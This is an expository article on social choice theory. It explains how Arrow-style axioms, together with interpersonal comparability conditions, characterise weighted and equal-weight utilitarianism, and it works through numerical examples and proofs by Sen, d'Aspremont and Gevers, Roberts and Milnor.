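# Characterisations of weighted utilitarianism from Arrow's axioms

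## Arrow's problem restated with utilities

Weighted utilitarianism ranks social alternatives, such as policies or income distributions, by multiplying each person's utility by a fixed weight and adding the products. The alternative with the larger total ranks higher. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism gives everyone equal weight. The economist Kenneth Arrow did not have such rules in mind when he published his impossibility theorem in 1951, because he thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. From the 1970s on, however, social choice theorists showed that conditions much like his lead to weighted sums if the rule may use utility numbers and compare them, at least partly, between people.

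### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered a finite group of people, each of whom ranks the same set of alternatives, and looked for a rule that turns any list of individual rankings into one social ranking. Majority vote can fail to produce a social ranking even with three people and three alternatives. Suppose Ann ranks x above y above z, Ben ranks y above z above x, and Cleo ranks z above x above y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, which is a cycle rather than a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

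Arrow listed properties that a rule might have and investigated which rules have them all, rather than examining voting methods one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form. The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings; with ties allowed, three people and three alternatives already yield 13³ = 2,197 combinations. The social ranking must always be complete and transitive. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, then society must rank x above y. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference is also society's, whatever the others prefer. Finally, the social ranking of x and y may depend only on how individuals rank x and y, a condition Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

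His theorem is that, with at least two people and at least three alternatives, no rule meets all of these conditions.

Majority voting fails transitivity. The Borda count, which awards points by position (here 2, 1 and 0), always gives a ranking but fails independence. In the example, all three alternatives get 3 points. If Ben moves x from last place to second, x beats y by 4 points to 3, although nobody has changed how they rank x against y.

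Rankings also provide little information for judging distributions. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give the example of someone who believes that utility rises with income at a diminishing rate and that society should maximise the sum of utilities. This simple and very common view cannot be stated in Arrow's model, because the model contains no utility numbers to add.

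### From rankings to utility profiles

In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the list of rankings with a list of utility functions. Each person i has a function Uᵢ that assigns a real number to every alternative, and the list U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) is a *utility profile*. A *social welfare functional* assigns a complete and transitive social ranking to every utility profile in its *domain*, the set of profiles for which it must give an answer. Here is one utility profile that fits the rankings of Ann, Ben and Cleo:

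| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| y | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| z | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Majority voting still cycles on this profile. The sum does not: it puts y first, then x, then z.

Sen's framework contains Arrow's, as d'Aspremont (1985) points out in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, at least where numbers can represent the individual preferences. Arrow's problem is the special case in which the functional may use only the rankings given by the numbers. The more general framework requires somebody to choose the numbers before the functional can be applied, and d'Aspremont and Gevers concede that thoroughly rational observers may disagree about them. The theorems take the utility profile as given, so they do not depend on any one reading of "utility", which may stand for satisfaction of preferences, for well-being, or for some index of a person's opportunities.

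### The basic axioms

Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. U(x) denotes the list of everyone's utilities in x, so U(x) = (6, 0, 3) in the table.

*Independence* now means that if two profiles U and V agree on x and y, so that U(x) = V(x) and U(y) = V(y), then the social ranking of x and y is the same under both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, stress that this is weaker than Arrow's own condition. Suppose Cleo's utilities double, to 6, 0 and 8. No individual ranking has changed, so Arrow's condition requires the social ranking of x and y to stay the same. But the sums for x and y go from 9 and 10 to 12 and 10, which reverses their ranking. Adding utilities therefore violates Arrow's independence. It satisfies the utility version because the comparison of x with y uses only the six numbers in those two rows.

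*Pareto indifference* requires society to be indifferent between x and y if U(x) = U(y). It rules out any appeal to features of the alternatives that don't affect anyone's utility. *Strong Pareto* adds that x ranks strictly above y if nobody is worse off in x than in y and at least one person is better off. Arrow's unanimity condition applies only when everyone is better off.

*Anonymity* replaces the ban on dictators and is much stronger. It requires the social ranking to stay the same when people exchange utility functions, for example when Ben gets Cleo's column of the table and Cleo gets Ben's.

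*Continuity* is a condition on rules that rank lists of utilities directly. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) defines it as the requirement that, for every list u, the set of lists at least as good as u and the set of lists no better than u are both closed. So if u ranks strictly above v, sufficiently small changes in the utilities do not reverse the ranking.

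### Which comparisons between people the rule may use

None of these axioms restricts what the utility numbers mean. A further kind of condition does this by requiring the social ranking to stay the same whenever the profile undergoes certain transformations, because the transformed profile is taken to carry the same usable information as the original. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (D'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) sets out six such conditions, three of which matter most for weighted sums.

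Under *non-comparability*, each person's utility may be rescaled and shifted separately, so Uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ, with every bᵢ positive. Under *unit comparability*, the shifts may still differ, but everyone's utility must be rescaled by the same factor, so Uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bUᵢ. Under *full comparability*, the shift must also be the same for everyone, so Uᵢ becomes a + bUᵢ.

A statement about utilities is usable under one of these conditions if no permitted transformation can change it from true to false. All five statements below are true of the table above.

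| Statement | Non-comparability | Unit comparability | Full comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is better off in x than in y (6 against 5) | survives | survives | survives |
| Ann gains more from z to y than from y to x (5 against 1) | survives | survives | survives |
| Ben gains more from x to y than Cleo loses (5 against 3) | fails | survives | survives |
| The sum is higher in y than in x (10 against 9) | fails | survives | survives |
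| In x, Cleo is better off than Ben (3 against 0) | fails | fails | survives |

Every failure comes from one of two transformations. Doubling only Cleo's utilities raises her loss from 3 to 6, which exceeds Ben's gain, and reverses the order of the sums. Of the three conditions, only non-comparability permits this. Adding 4 to all of Ben's utilities puts him at 4 in x, above Cleo's 3. Unit comparability permits that shift, but it raises all three sums by 4 and so does not change their order.

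The more transformations a condition permits, the less information the functional may use, so fewer functionals satisfy it. Non-comparability is therefore the strongest of the three axioms and full comparability the weakest. For example, maximin ranks alternatives by the utility of whoever is worst off. In the table the lowest utility is 0 in every row, so maximin yields a three-way tie. After the shift in Ben's utilities, the lowest numbers are 3, 0 and 0, and maximin ranks x first. Unit comparability thus excludes maximin. Because full comparability allows it, a theorem that assumes only full comparability needs another axiom to exclude it.

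Non-comparability preserves more information than Arrow's own framework, which permits any increasing transformation of each person's utility. Such transformations need not preserve Ann's second comparison in the table, of one of her gains with another. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 restatement of Arrow's result, a functional on all profiles that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and non-comparability is dictatorial despite this extra information. Avoiding dictatorship without giving up the other conditions therefore requires comparisons between persons.

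### The family of utilitarian rules

A functional is *weighted utilitarian* if there are non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ, not all zero and the same for every profile, such that x is at least as good as y exactly when

Σ λᵢUᵢ(x) ≥ Σ λᵢUᵢ(y).

Every such rule satisfies unit comparability. Replacing Uᵢ by aᵢ + bUᵢ multiplies each weighted sum by b and adds the same constant, Σ λᵢaᵢ, to all of them, so their order does not change. The definition also admits some unattractive rules, such as a dictatorship by Ann, which has weights (1, 0, 0). Strong Pareto excludes any zero weight, since a gain to a person with zero weight would leave the total unchanged.

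*Equal-weight utilitarianism* gives everyone the same weight, and it is the only weighted rule that satisfies anonymity on a domain of all profiles. With weights (1, 1, 2), for example, the weighted sums for x and y are 12 and 10. If Ben and Cleo exchange columns, the sums become 9 and 15, so the social ranking depends on who has which utilities.

Without continuity, theorems often establish only *weak weighted utilitarianism*, under which a higher weighted sum implies strict social preference but equal sums need not imply indifference. With weights (2, 1, 1), x and y both have a weighted sum of 15. A weighted utilitarian functional must therefore rank them as equally good, but a weak one may break the tie in Ann's favour and rank x above y. That tie-break violates continuity, because an arbitrarily small improvement for Ben in y, say from 5 to 5.001, would reverse the ranking. Blackorby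 and Bossert call the equal-weight version of this class "weakly utilitarian".

*Transformed utilitarianism* ranks alternatives by Σ gᵢ(Uᵢ(x)), where each gᵢ is an increasing function that need not be linear. If the function is concave and the same for everyone, the rule favours equality of utilities. For example, using g(t) = −e⁻ᵗ means minimising the sum of e⁻ᵗ over everybody's utilities. For the table, that sum is about 1.05 in x and 1.01 in y, so y wins, as it does under plain addition. Adding 4 to all of Ben's utilities changes the sums to 0.07 and 1.01, so x wins instead. Unit comparability does not allow this reversal, so it rules out the functional. In the theorems, the comparability conditions separate linear sums from the many other additive rules in this way.

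"Generalised utilitarianism" has two meanings in the literature. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson use it for a sum of utilities transformed by one common function g, while others use it for a linear sum of utilities whose weights can differ between people. The two families overlap only in equal-weight utilitarianism, so readers need to check the formula to see which one a theorem that "characterises generalised utilitarianism" is about.

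### One profile or many

Some of the axioms, such as Pareto indifference and strong Pareto, concern a single profile, so they constrain the social ranking even if the domain contains only the table above. Independence, anonymity and the comparability conditions link the social rankings of different profiles. Independence, for example, imposes no restriction when the domain contains only one profile.

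A *single-profile* theorem derives a property of the social ranking for one given utility profile. A *multi-profile* theorem uses axioms that connect profiles. Arrow wanted a rule that people could adopt before knowing their preferences, so he required it to handle many profiles. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, there is no reason to expect the new social ordering to resemble the old one in any particular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen later argued that the real disagreement is about the connecting axioms, not the size of the domain. That seems right, since a functional can cover every profile and still treat each one separately.

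The best-known single-profile result, John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about preferences over lotteries, yields a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, takes up Sen's complaint that the weights may depend on the utilities being summed. Such a theorem allows weights of (1, 1, 1) for the table above and (1, 1, 2) for the next profile. A rule like that is hardly utilitarianism, in which the weights are supposed to be fixed before the utilities are known. Mongin adds that equal weights rest on a requirement of symmetry between persons, which strictly speaking cannot be stated for a single profile. The point needs some qualification in the intermediate case where each person's preferences stay fixed and only the numbers representing them vary.

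Even a multi-profile theorem may establish only that some constant weights exist, leaving open what determines them. Doubling Cleo's weight gives the same totals as doubling her utilities: 12, 10 and 11. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the unit used to measure the utility it multiplies. Anonymity makes the weights equal, but equal weights can be defended only if the choice of units can be defended too.

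The domain must also be rich enough for proofs in this field, which construct profiles with convenient utilities and need every such profile to belong to the domain. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers formulate a condition that is often sufficient: for any three lists of individual utilities, some profile in the domain assigns exactly those lists to some three alternatives. The domain of all logically possible profiles satisfies this condition whenever there are at least three alternatives, but that domain is not always sensible. If the alternatives are divisions of a fixed income, d'Aspremont observes, it may be unreasonable to admit profiles in which somebody's utility falls as their own income rises. And if the alternatives include lotteries and utilities are expected utilities, an even chance of y or z must have a utility halfway between those of y and z, so the three utilities cannot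 all be chosen freely.

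## What independence and the Pareto condition do to cardinal utilities

Under non-comparability, one person's gains can still be compared with each other, but independence prevents the social ranking from using these comparisons. Independence requires the social ranking of two alternatives to depend only on people's utilities for those two, and comparing two of a person's gains requires that person's utilities for at least three alternatives.

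### Why intensities drop out

A rescaling and a shift can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, 9.5 + 0.5t turns 1 and 3 into 10 and 11. Building on a remark of Sen's, d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that, under independence, non-comparability is equivalent to its ordinal counterpart, the condition that no increasing transformation of anybody's utilities affects the social ranking.

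One direction is immediate, since rescalings by positive factors and shifts are themselves increasing. For the other, suppose that increasing transformations, one for each person, turn the profile U into V, and pick any two alternatives x and y. For each person who is not indifferent between them, put

bᵢ = (Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(y)) / (Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y)) and aᵢ = Vᵢ(x) − bᵢUᵢ(x).

Here bᵢ is positive because both differences have the same sign. For anyone who is indifferent, let bᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = Vᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(x). Let W be the profile with Wᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ. By non-comparability, W and U have the same social ranking. But W agrees with V on x and y, so by independence W and V have the same social ranking of x and y. Hence the social rankings for U and V agree on x and y. Since x and y were arbitrary, the two rankings are the same.

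The transformation may differ from pair to pair. Suppose Ann's utilities for x, y and z change from 6, 5 and 0 to 6, 1 and 0. Her ranking stays the same, but her larger gain was from z to y and is now from y to x, so no single rescaling and shift can produce the new numbers. Transforming each pair separately can: 5t − 24 gives the new values for x and y, t/5 gives them for y and z, and x and z need no change. These pairwise transformations are enough to keep the social ranking the same.

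With four or more alternatives, nothing is gained by the obvious response of relaxing independence so that the social ranking of three alternatives may depend on all the utilities in those three. The relaxed condition still implies ordinary independence, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show with an argument they take from Blau. Let U and V be profiles that agree on x and y, and let z and w be two other alternatives. Choose a profile W that agrees with both on x and y, with U on z, and with V on w. By the relaxed condition, the social ranking of x, y and z is the same under W as under U, and the social ranking of x, y and w is the same under W as under V. So the social ranking of x and y is the same under U as under V.

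Forbidding separate shifts while still allowing separate rescalings does not enlarge the set of possible rules either. If we divide Ann's utilities by 5 and add 1 to everyone's, then multiply Ann's by 5 and subtract 1 from everyone's, Ann's utilities rise by 4 and nobody else's change. These two permitted steps produce a separate shift, and d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that every transformation allowed by non-comparability can arise in this way. A common unit does enlarge the set, since unit comparability admits weighted sums.

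### Sen's impossibility theorem

Sen showed in 1970 that, with at least two people and at least three alternatives, no functional on all utility profiles satisfies independence, non-comparability, weak Pareto (another name for Arrow's unanimity condition) and non-dictatorship. Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences and Pairwise Utilitarianism* that non-comparability effectively turns the problem into one of aggregating rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

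Arrow's theorem has a short proof that shows where the theorem relies on a transitive social ranking. A group is *decisive* for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Weak Pareto implies that the whole population is decisive for every pair.

A person who is decisive over one pair of options is a dictator. Suppose Ann alone is decisive for x over y. Suppose also that she ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Society ranks x above y because Ann is decisive, and y above z by weak Pareto, so it ranks x above z. The others can rank x and z in any way, so by independence society ranks x above z whenever Ann does. Similar steps show that she is decisive over every other pair.

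It remains to find such a person. Of all the groups that are decisive for some pair, take a smallest one, G, and let x over y be its pair. Suppose that G contains Ann and at least one other person, and consider these preferences, which follow the pattern of Condorcet's cycle:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | y | z |
| The rest of G | z | x | y |
| Everyone else | y | z | x |

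Society ranks x above y because G is decisive. It cannot rank x above z, because only Ann prefers x to z. She would then be decisive alone, which contradicts the choice of G as a smallest decisive group. So z is at least as good as x, and by transitivity z ranks above y. But only the other members of G prefer z to y, so they form a decisive group smaller than G, which is again a contradiction. G therefore has only one member, who is a dictator.

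### Utilities for lotteries

Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's impossibility would still hold if both individuals and society expressed their preferences by von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which rank lotteries by expected utility. Schmeidler and Kalai proved this under an additional continuity axiom in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977). Brandl and Brandt explain that in this model each person supplies a utility function that is unique up to rescaling and shifting, and the rule must return a social utility function of the same kind. The theorem requires at least four alternatives.

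The independence condition in this theorem applies only to sets made up of all the lotteries over some of the alternatives, so it is weaker than one that covers every pair of lotteries. For example, when society chooses between y for certain and an equal chance of x or z, independence for pairs of lotteries would let it use only each person's ranking of those two options. The weaker condition also lets it use the fact that Ann, whose utilities for x, y and z are 6, 5 and 0, is indifferent between y and a lottery with a 5/6 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of z. The condition therefore allows some use of preference intensities, but the impossibility still follows: society must always adopt one particular person's preferences over lotteries. To get this result from the weaker condition, the theorem also assumes that social preferences obey expected utility theory. Sen's theorem does not assume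 this, and Mongin later proved a counterpart of Sen's theorem for profiles of expected utilities.

Schmeidler and Kalai state that Samuelson's conjecture fails without the continuity axiom, while Brandl and Brandt credit Hylland (1980), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, with observing that the theorem does not require it. If both statements are right, Hylland's version presumably differs in some other condition too.

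### Relaxing social transitivity

The proof of Arrow's theorem used a rather strong form of transitivity, in which z is better than y whenever z is at least as good as x and x is better than y. If only strict social preference has to be transitive, a requirement known as *quasi-transitivity*, society may be indifferent between x and z in the table above, and the contradiction disappears. One rule that becomes available has no dictator but gives everyone a veto, since it ranks x above y if everyone prefers x and otherwise declares a tie.

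Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein examined such possibilities in 1972, and Tanaka (2005), in *社会的選択理論の諸相* ("Aspects of Social Choice Theory"), presents their theorems with full proofs. The theorems assume transitive individual rankings, the domain of all such rankings, independence and weak Pareto. If social preference need only be quasi-transitive, any rule that meets these conditions is an oligarchy, of which dictatorship is the one-member case. In an oligarchy, there is a group such that society prefers x to y whenever all its members do. Each member also has a veto, so if one member prefers x to y, society cannot rank y above x.

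To get from oligarchy back to dictatorship, Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein add *positive responsiveness*. Under this condition, if society ranks x at least as high as y, and one person's ranking of the two then moves in favour of x while nobody else's changes, society must rank x strictly above y. With three or more people, this forces a dictator. Without one, at least two people, say Ann and Ben, would have vetoes. Whenever they disagreed about x and y, society would have to be indifferent, whatever a third person, Cleo, thought. But under positive responsiveness, a change in Cleo's ranking in favour of x or y would have to break the tie. The theorem does not hold for two people, since majority voting, with ties when they disagree, meets every condition.

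A still weaker requirement is *acyclicity*, which only forbids a chain of strict social preferences from returning to its starting point. With four or more people and positive responsiveness, somebody must then have a veto over every pair of alternatives. Tanaka gives a three-person rule without such a veto, so the result does not extend to three people. It also fails without positive responsiveness. Suppose that a strict social preference requires the agreement of all but one person for one special pair of alternatives and unanimity for every other pair, and that society is otherwise indifferent. Nobody has a veto over the special pair, and no cycle can arise, because at least one person would have to share every preference in it.

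These results apply to utilities as well as rankings, because the argument that reduced non-comparable utilities to rankings dealt with one pair at a time and never used social transitivity. How much the results count against weaker forms of rationality depends on positive responsiveness. This condition is demanding in a large society because it requires that a single voter among millions be able to break any tie, which excludes most supermajority rules. Without it, quasi-transitivity permits a rule that gives everyone a veto, which tends to produce deadlock rather than dictatorship.

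Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity in a setting with lotteries and still arrive at an additive rule. Each person prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to yield the better outcome. Her score for a pair of certain outcomes is +1 if she prefers the first, −1 if she prefers the second and 0 if she is indifferent, and her score for a pair of lotteries is the average of these, weighted by the probabilities in the two lotteries. The rule adds up these averages across people, with equal weights if it is anonymous. Between certain outcomes this is majority voting, and in Condorcet's example no lottery beats an equal chance of x, y and z. Unlike Bentham's sum, the rule ignores how strongly people prefer one certain outcome to another.

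### The welfarism theorem

When comparisons between persons are admissible, independence and Pareto indifference together reduce the choice of a functional to the choice of one ordering of utility lists. The key step is to prove a property called *strong neutrality*. Suppose x and y have the same utility lists in one profile as s and t have in another. Then society ranks x against y in the first profile exactly as it ranks s against t in the second. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved this in 1977 from independence and strong Pareto, but their proof uses only the Pareto indifference part of strong Pareto.

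The hardest case is the one in which x and y trade places. Let a and b be two lists of utilities, one number for each person. In profile U, x has list a and y has list b. In profile V it is the other way round. Write x ≽ y for "society ranks x at least as high as y". The claim is that x ≽ y under U exactly when y ≽ x under V. The proof brings in a third alternative z and three auxiliary profiles, A, B and C:

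| | U | A | B | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | a | b | b | b |
| y | b | b | b | a | a |
| z | anything | a | a | a | anything |

Each of the following statements is equivalent to the next:

1. x ≽ y under U.
2. x ≽ y under A, by independence, since U and A agree on x and y.
3. z ≽ y under A, because x and z have the same list there and Pareto indifference makes them equally good.
4. z ≽ y under B, by independence.
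5. z ≽ x under B, because x and y have the same list.
6. z ≽ x under C, by independence.
7. y ≽ x under C, because y and z have the same list.
8. y ≽ x under V, by independence.

The third alternative serves as an intermediate step in swapping the roles of the other two. The result is false with only two alternatives. Suppose these are x and y, with x the status quo, and society ranks x above y whenever moving to y would make somebody worse off, and otherwise follows strong Pareto. This rule satisfies independence and strong Pareto, yet it favours x because x is the status quo.

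D'Aspremont gives a version of the argument that covers all pairs at once. If x and y have lists a and b in U, and s and t have the same lists in V, we can choose a z different from both y and t. We then replace x with z, y with t, and finally z with s, using one auxiliary profile for each replacement. The condition on z is misprinted in d'Aspremont's published proof, and Peter Hammond corrects it in a footnote to *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem* (2021).

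The social ranking now gives an ordering of utility lists. List u ranks at least as high as list v if x ≽ y in a profile where alternative x has list u and another alternative, y, has list v. By neutrality, the result is the same for every such profile and pair of alternatives. The ordering is complete because the social ranking is. It is transitive because any three lists can be assigned to three alternatives in a single profile, where the social ranking is transitive. This step also needs a third alternative.

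Conditions on the functional become conditions on this ordering. Under unit comparability, for example, adding the same list to both u and v cannot change how they rank. Anonymity makes two lists equally good if they contain the same numbers in a different order. Suppose x has the list (6, 0, 3), y has (0, 6, 3), and society ranks x above y. If Ann and Ben exchange utility functions, x still ranks above y by anonymity, but now x has (0, 6, 3) and y has (6, 0, 3). Each list would then rank above the other, which is impossible, so they must be equally good.

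Two theorems in Morreau and Weymark (2016), *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, show what each axiom contributes. On any domain, Pareto indifference alone gives each profile its own ordering of the utility lists that occur in it. Independence merges these into one ordering for all profiles, so anyone who wants weights that stay constant from profile to profile has good reason to assume it. A rule that first sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1 satisfies Pareto indifference but not independence, and the weights it puts on the original utilities change with the profile.

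### Roberts's version with weak Pareto

Arrow assumed weak Pareto but not Pareto indifference, so the welfarism theorem does not cover every rule that his theorem covers. For example, a rule that ranks alternatives by Ann's utility and breaks ties alphabetically satisfies independence and weak Pareto, but it ranks x above y even when everybody is equally well off in both.

Kevin Roberts claimed in 1980 that features other than utility can do little more than this. According to his theorem, a functional on all profiles that satisfies independence, weak Pareto and a condition called weak continuity has a continuous function W of utility lists behind it. W rises whenever everyone's utility rises, and

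if W(U(x)) > W(U(y)), then society ranks x above y.

The implication runs only one way, because when two alternatives have equal W, another criterion may rank them. In the example, W is Ann's utility and alphabetical order breaks ties. Weak weighted utilitarianism has the same one-way form, with a weighted sum of utilities as W.

Weak continuity requires that, for every profile and any positive margins, however small, there be a second profile with the same social ranking in which everybody's utility in every alternative is lower, by less than the margin. Hammond discovered that this is not quite enough. His counterexample has two people and ranks utility lists (v₁, v₂) by the following function:

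- v₁ + v₂, where this sum is zero or negative;
- 1 + min(v₁ + 2v₂, 2v₁ + v₂), where the minimum is positive;
- exp[(v₁ + 2v₂)(2v₁ + v₂) / 3(v₁ + v₂)], in the two wedges that remain.

The resulting functional satisfies independence, strong Pareto and weak continuity. But the function has what Hammond calls a "cliff" of height 1 at the origin, and all the indifference curves in the wedges run towards the origin. A continuous W of Roberts's kind would have to be constant along each curve, so its value throughout the wedges would equal its value at the origin. But the wedges contain both (2, −1.5) and (2.1, −1.4), and W would have to be higher at the second because both people are better off there.

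Hammond repairs the theorem with *pairwise continuity*. Roughly, if society strictly prefers x to y, it must still do so in some profile where x has become worse for everyone by at least a certain amount, while y has become worse by less than a given margin, if at all. The amount may depend on the margin but must be the same for all profiles, which weak continuity did not require.

The correction makes no difference under non-comparability, unit comparability or full comparability. All three permit a common shift, so subtracting a small constant from every utility gives the profile that pairwise continuity requires. An earlier draft, also titled *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond 1996), points out that the exception is a framework that permits only separate rescalings, without shifts, and in which utilities can be positive or negative.

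### What welfarism leaves out

Under strong neutrality, a social ranking depends only on each alternative's list of utilities. Sen objected with two cases, which d'Aspremont reproduces. In the first, a rich person has utility 10 without a redistributive tax and 8 with it, while a poor person has 4 without the tax and 7 with it. In the second, a cheerful, healthy motorcyclist has utility 10 if he rides past and 8 if he falls into a ditch. A miserable pedestrian, who did nothing to cause the fall, has 4 if the motorcyclist rides past and 7 if he can laugh at the accident. The utilities are the same in both cases, so a welfarist who supports the tax must also rank the accident above its absence.

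One reply is to restrict what counts as utility. If malicious pleasure is excluded, the two cases no longer match. D'Aspremont accepts that Sen's objection grows stronger the more "utility" merely describes pleasure or desire, and the more arbitrary the set of alternatives is. Samuelson also disliked neutrality, but he started from the view that welfare economics deals with only one profile, where independence has no force and neutrality has to be assumed separately.

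Giving up Pareto indifference, which forces society to be indifferent between the tax and the accident if they give everyone the same utilities, achieves little by itself. By Roberts's theorem, in its corrected form, the special features of the accident could still only break ties. If W is higher for the accident's utilities, (8, 7), than for (10, 4), society still prefers the accident.

Suppose a society of two people, Ann and Ben, ranks alternatives by the sum of their utilities, plus a bonus of 3 points for any alternative that respects a certain right. This rule satisfies independence and always yields a transitive ranking, but it violates weak Pareto. If Ann and Ben would each gain one point by moving from an alternative with the bonus to one without it, the sum of their utilities rises by only 2, so the rule ranks the alternative they both prefer lower. An unrestricted domain includes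 such profiles. A critic who wants rights to outweigh even a small amount of utility must therefore give up weak Pareto, independence, the continuity condition or the unrestricted domain.

### Real changes and changes of scale

Morreau and Weymark raise a different objection, which appeals only to well-being. A utility profile contains numbers but doesn't specify what they measure. If someone's utility goes from 1 to 2, she may be better off, or her well-being may just be measured in a smaller unit. The standard framework doesn't distinguish between these cases, and its axioms require the same response to both.

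Their example has two people, whose utilities can be read as life expectancies. Suppose 25 years is the lowest life expectancy society finds acceptable. If everyone reaches that level in both alternatives, society compares the sums of utilities. Otherwise it compares the positions of the worst off.

| | x | y | Threshold | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation, in years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x, by 110 to 100 |
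| All life expectancies halved, in years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y, by 25 to 20 |
| All life expectancies halved, in half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y, by 50 to 40 |

The last two rows describe the same lives, so they should have the same social ranking. But the last row has the same utility numbers as the first, so independence requires those two rows to have the same ranking as well. Independence therefore rules out giving priority to the worst off when things go badly, a policy that many people would find reasonable. Sen observed in 1977 that keeping the ranking the same when all utilities double is harmless if only the unit has changed, but quite a restriction if everyone's welfare has really risen.

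Morreau and Weymark remedy this by making the scales part of the input. A scale consists of the permitted numbers and their interpretation, and a functional assigns a social ranking to each combination of utilities and scales. Independence and Pareto indifference now apply only while the scales stay fixed. The comparability conditions apply only when utilities and scales change together, as when years become half-years. The proof of the welfarism theorem still works for any given scales, so there is one ordering of utility lists for each combination of scales instead of one for all.

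This greatly weakens the comparability conditions. For one chosen combination of scales, society may adopt any ordering that satisfies the other axioms. The comparability condition then only determines the corresponding orderings for other scales, such as the one on which a threshold of 25 years becomes 50 half-years. Unit comparability, anonymity and strong Pareto no longer single out the equal-weight sum. Even Arrow's conclusion no longer follows when utilities are ordinal and non-comparable, because the interpretation of the numbers provides information that the rankings lack. This is less surprising given that a common threshold of 25 years already treats a year of one person's life as comparable with a year of another's.

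The force of the objection depends on what utility means. Life expectancy has a unit that exists independently of the social ranking, so halving everyone's life expectancy is distinguishable from changing the unit. Requiring the ranking to stay the same after such a halving is therefore a substantive ethical assumption, which weighted sums satisfy and the threshold policy does not. Sen doubted that personal welfare has any natural unit. If utility merely represents a person's preferences over lotteries, and is unique only up to rescaling and shifting, it is hard to say what it would mean to actually halve it.

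## Weighted sums from comparisons of utility differences

Unit comparability allows one person's gains to be compared with another's, and every weighted sum satisfies it. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, with at least three alternatives and a domain of all utility profiles, equal-weight utilitarianism is the only functional that satisfies the Arrow-style axioms of independence and strong Pareto together with anonymity and unit comparability.

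The theorem needs all four axioms. Without independence, and with finitely many alternatives, society could rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Without strong Pareto, it could be indifferent between all alternatives. Without anonymity, it could use weights such as (1, 1, 2). Without unit comparability, it could adopt leximin, which ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the utility of the second worst-off, and so on.

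### Milnor's proof

The welfarism theorem reduces the problem to ranking lists of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers took the rest of the proof from the mathematician John Milnor, who used it in 1954 for decisions under uncertainty. In Milnor's problem, a list gives the payoffs of one action in each possible state of the world, and adding them up means treating all the states as equally likely.

For example, the lists (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) both sum to 12. The proof alternates between sorting each list from smallest to largest and subtracting the smaller of the two numbers in each position from both.

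| Operation | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Start (both already sorted) | (1, 5, 6) | (2, 3, 7) |
| Subtract (1, 3, 6) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

By anonymity, each sorted list is as good as the original. By unit comparability, subtracting preserves the ranking of the two lists. The final lists are identical, so the original lists are equally good.

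The procedure always ends this way if the sums are equal. After the first subtraction, each position has a zero in at least one of the lists. If any positive numbers remain, both lists contain some, because their sums are still equal. Sorting then puts a positive number last in both lists, and the next subtraction creates a new zero without removing an old one, so n rounds are enough for n people.

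Now suppose the sums differ, as with (1, 5, 9) and (2, 3, 7). Taking 1 from everyone in the first list gives (0, 4, 8), which sums to 12 and is therefore exactly as good as (2, 3, 7). But everyone is better off in (1, 5, 9) than in (0, 4, 8), so (1, 5, 9) ranks above (2, 3, 7).

This proof never rescales anybody's utilities, so it also works if utility has a natural unit and only separate shifts of people's utilities must leave the social ranking unchanged. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers also state the result in this form. They add an observation by Denicolò that the social ranking of lists need not be transitive if anonymity is strengthened slightly to require that reordering a list never affects how it compares with any other list. Relaxing transitivity allowed new rules when utilities were not comparable, but it allows none here, at least if we already accept that only utility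 lists matter. We would have to accept that separately, because the welfarism theorem still relies on transitivity.

### Dropping anonymity

Most of the theorem holds without anonymity. Independence, strong Pareto and unit comparability imply weak weighted utilitarianism, which determines how to rank any two options unless their weighted sums are equal. David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick proved a result of this kind for statistical decisions in 1954, and Kevin Roberts brought the method into social choice theory in 1980. Mongin gives a short version, which also applies to social preferences over lotteries because, given welfarism, unit comparability is equivalent to the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

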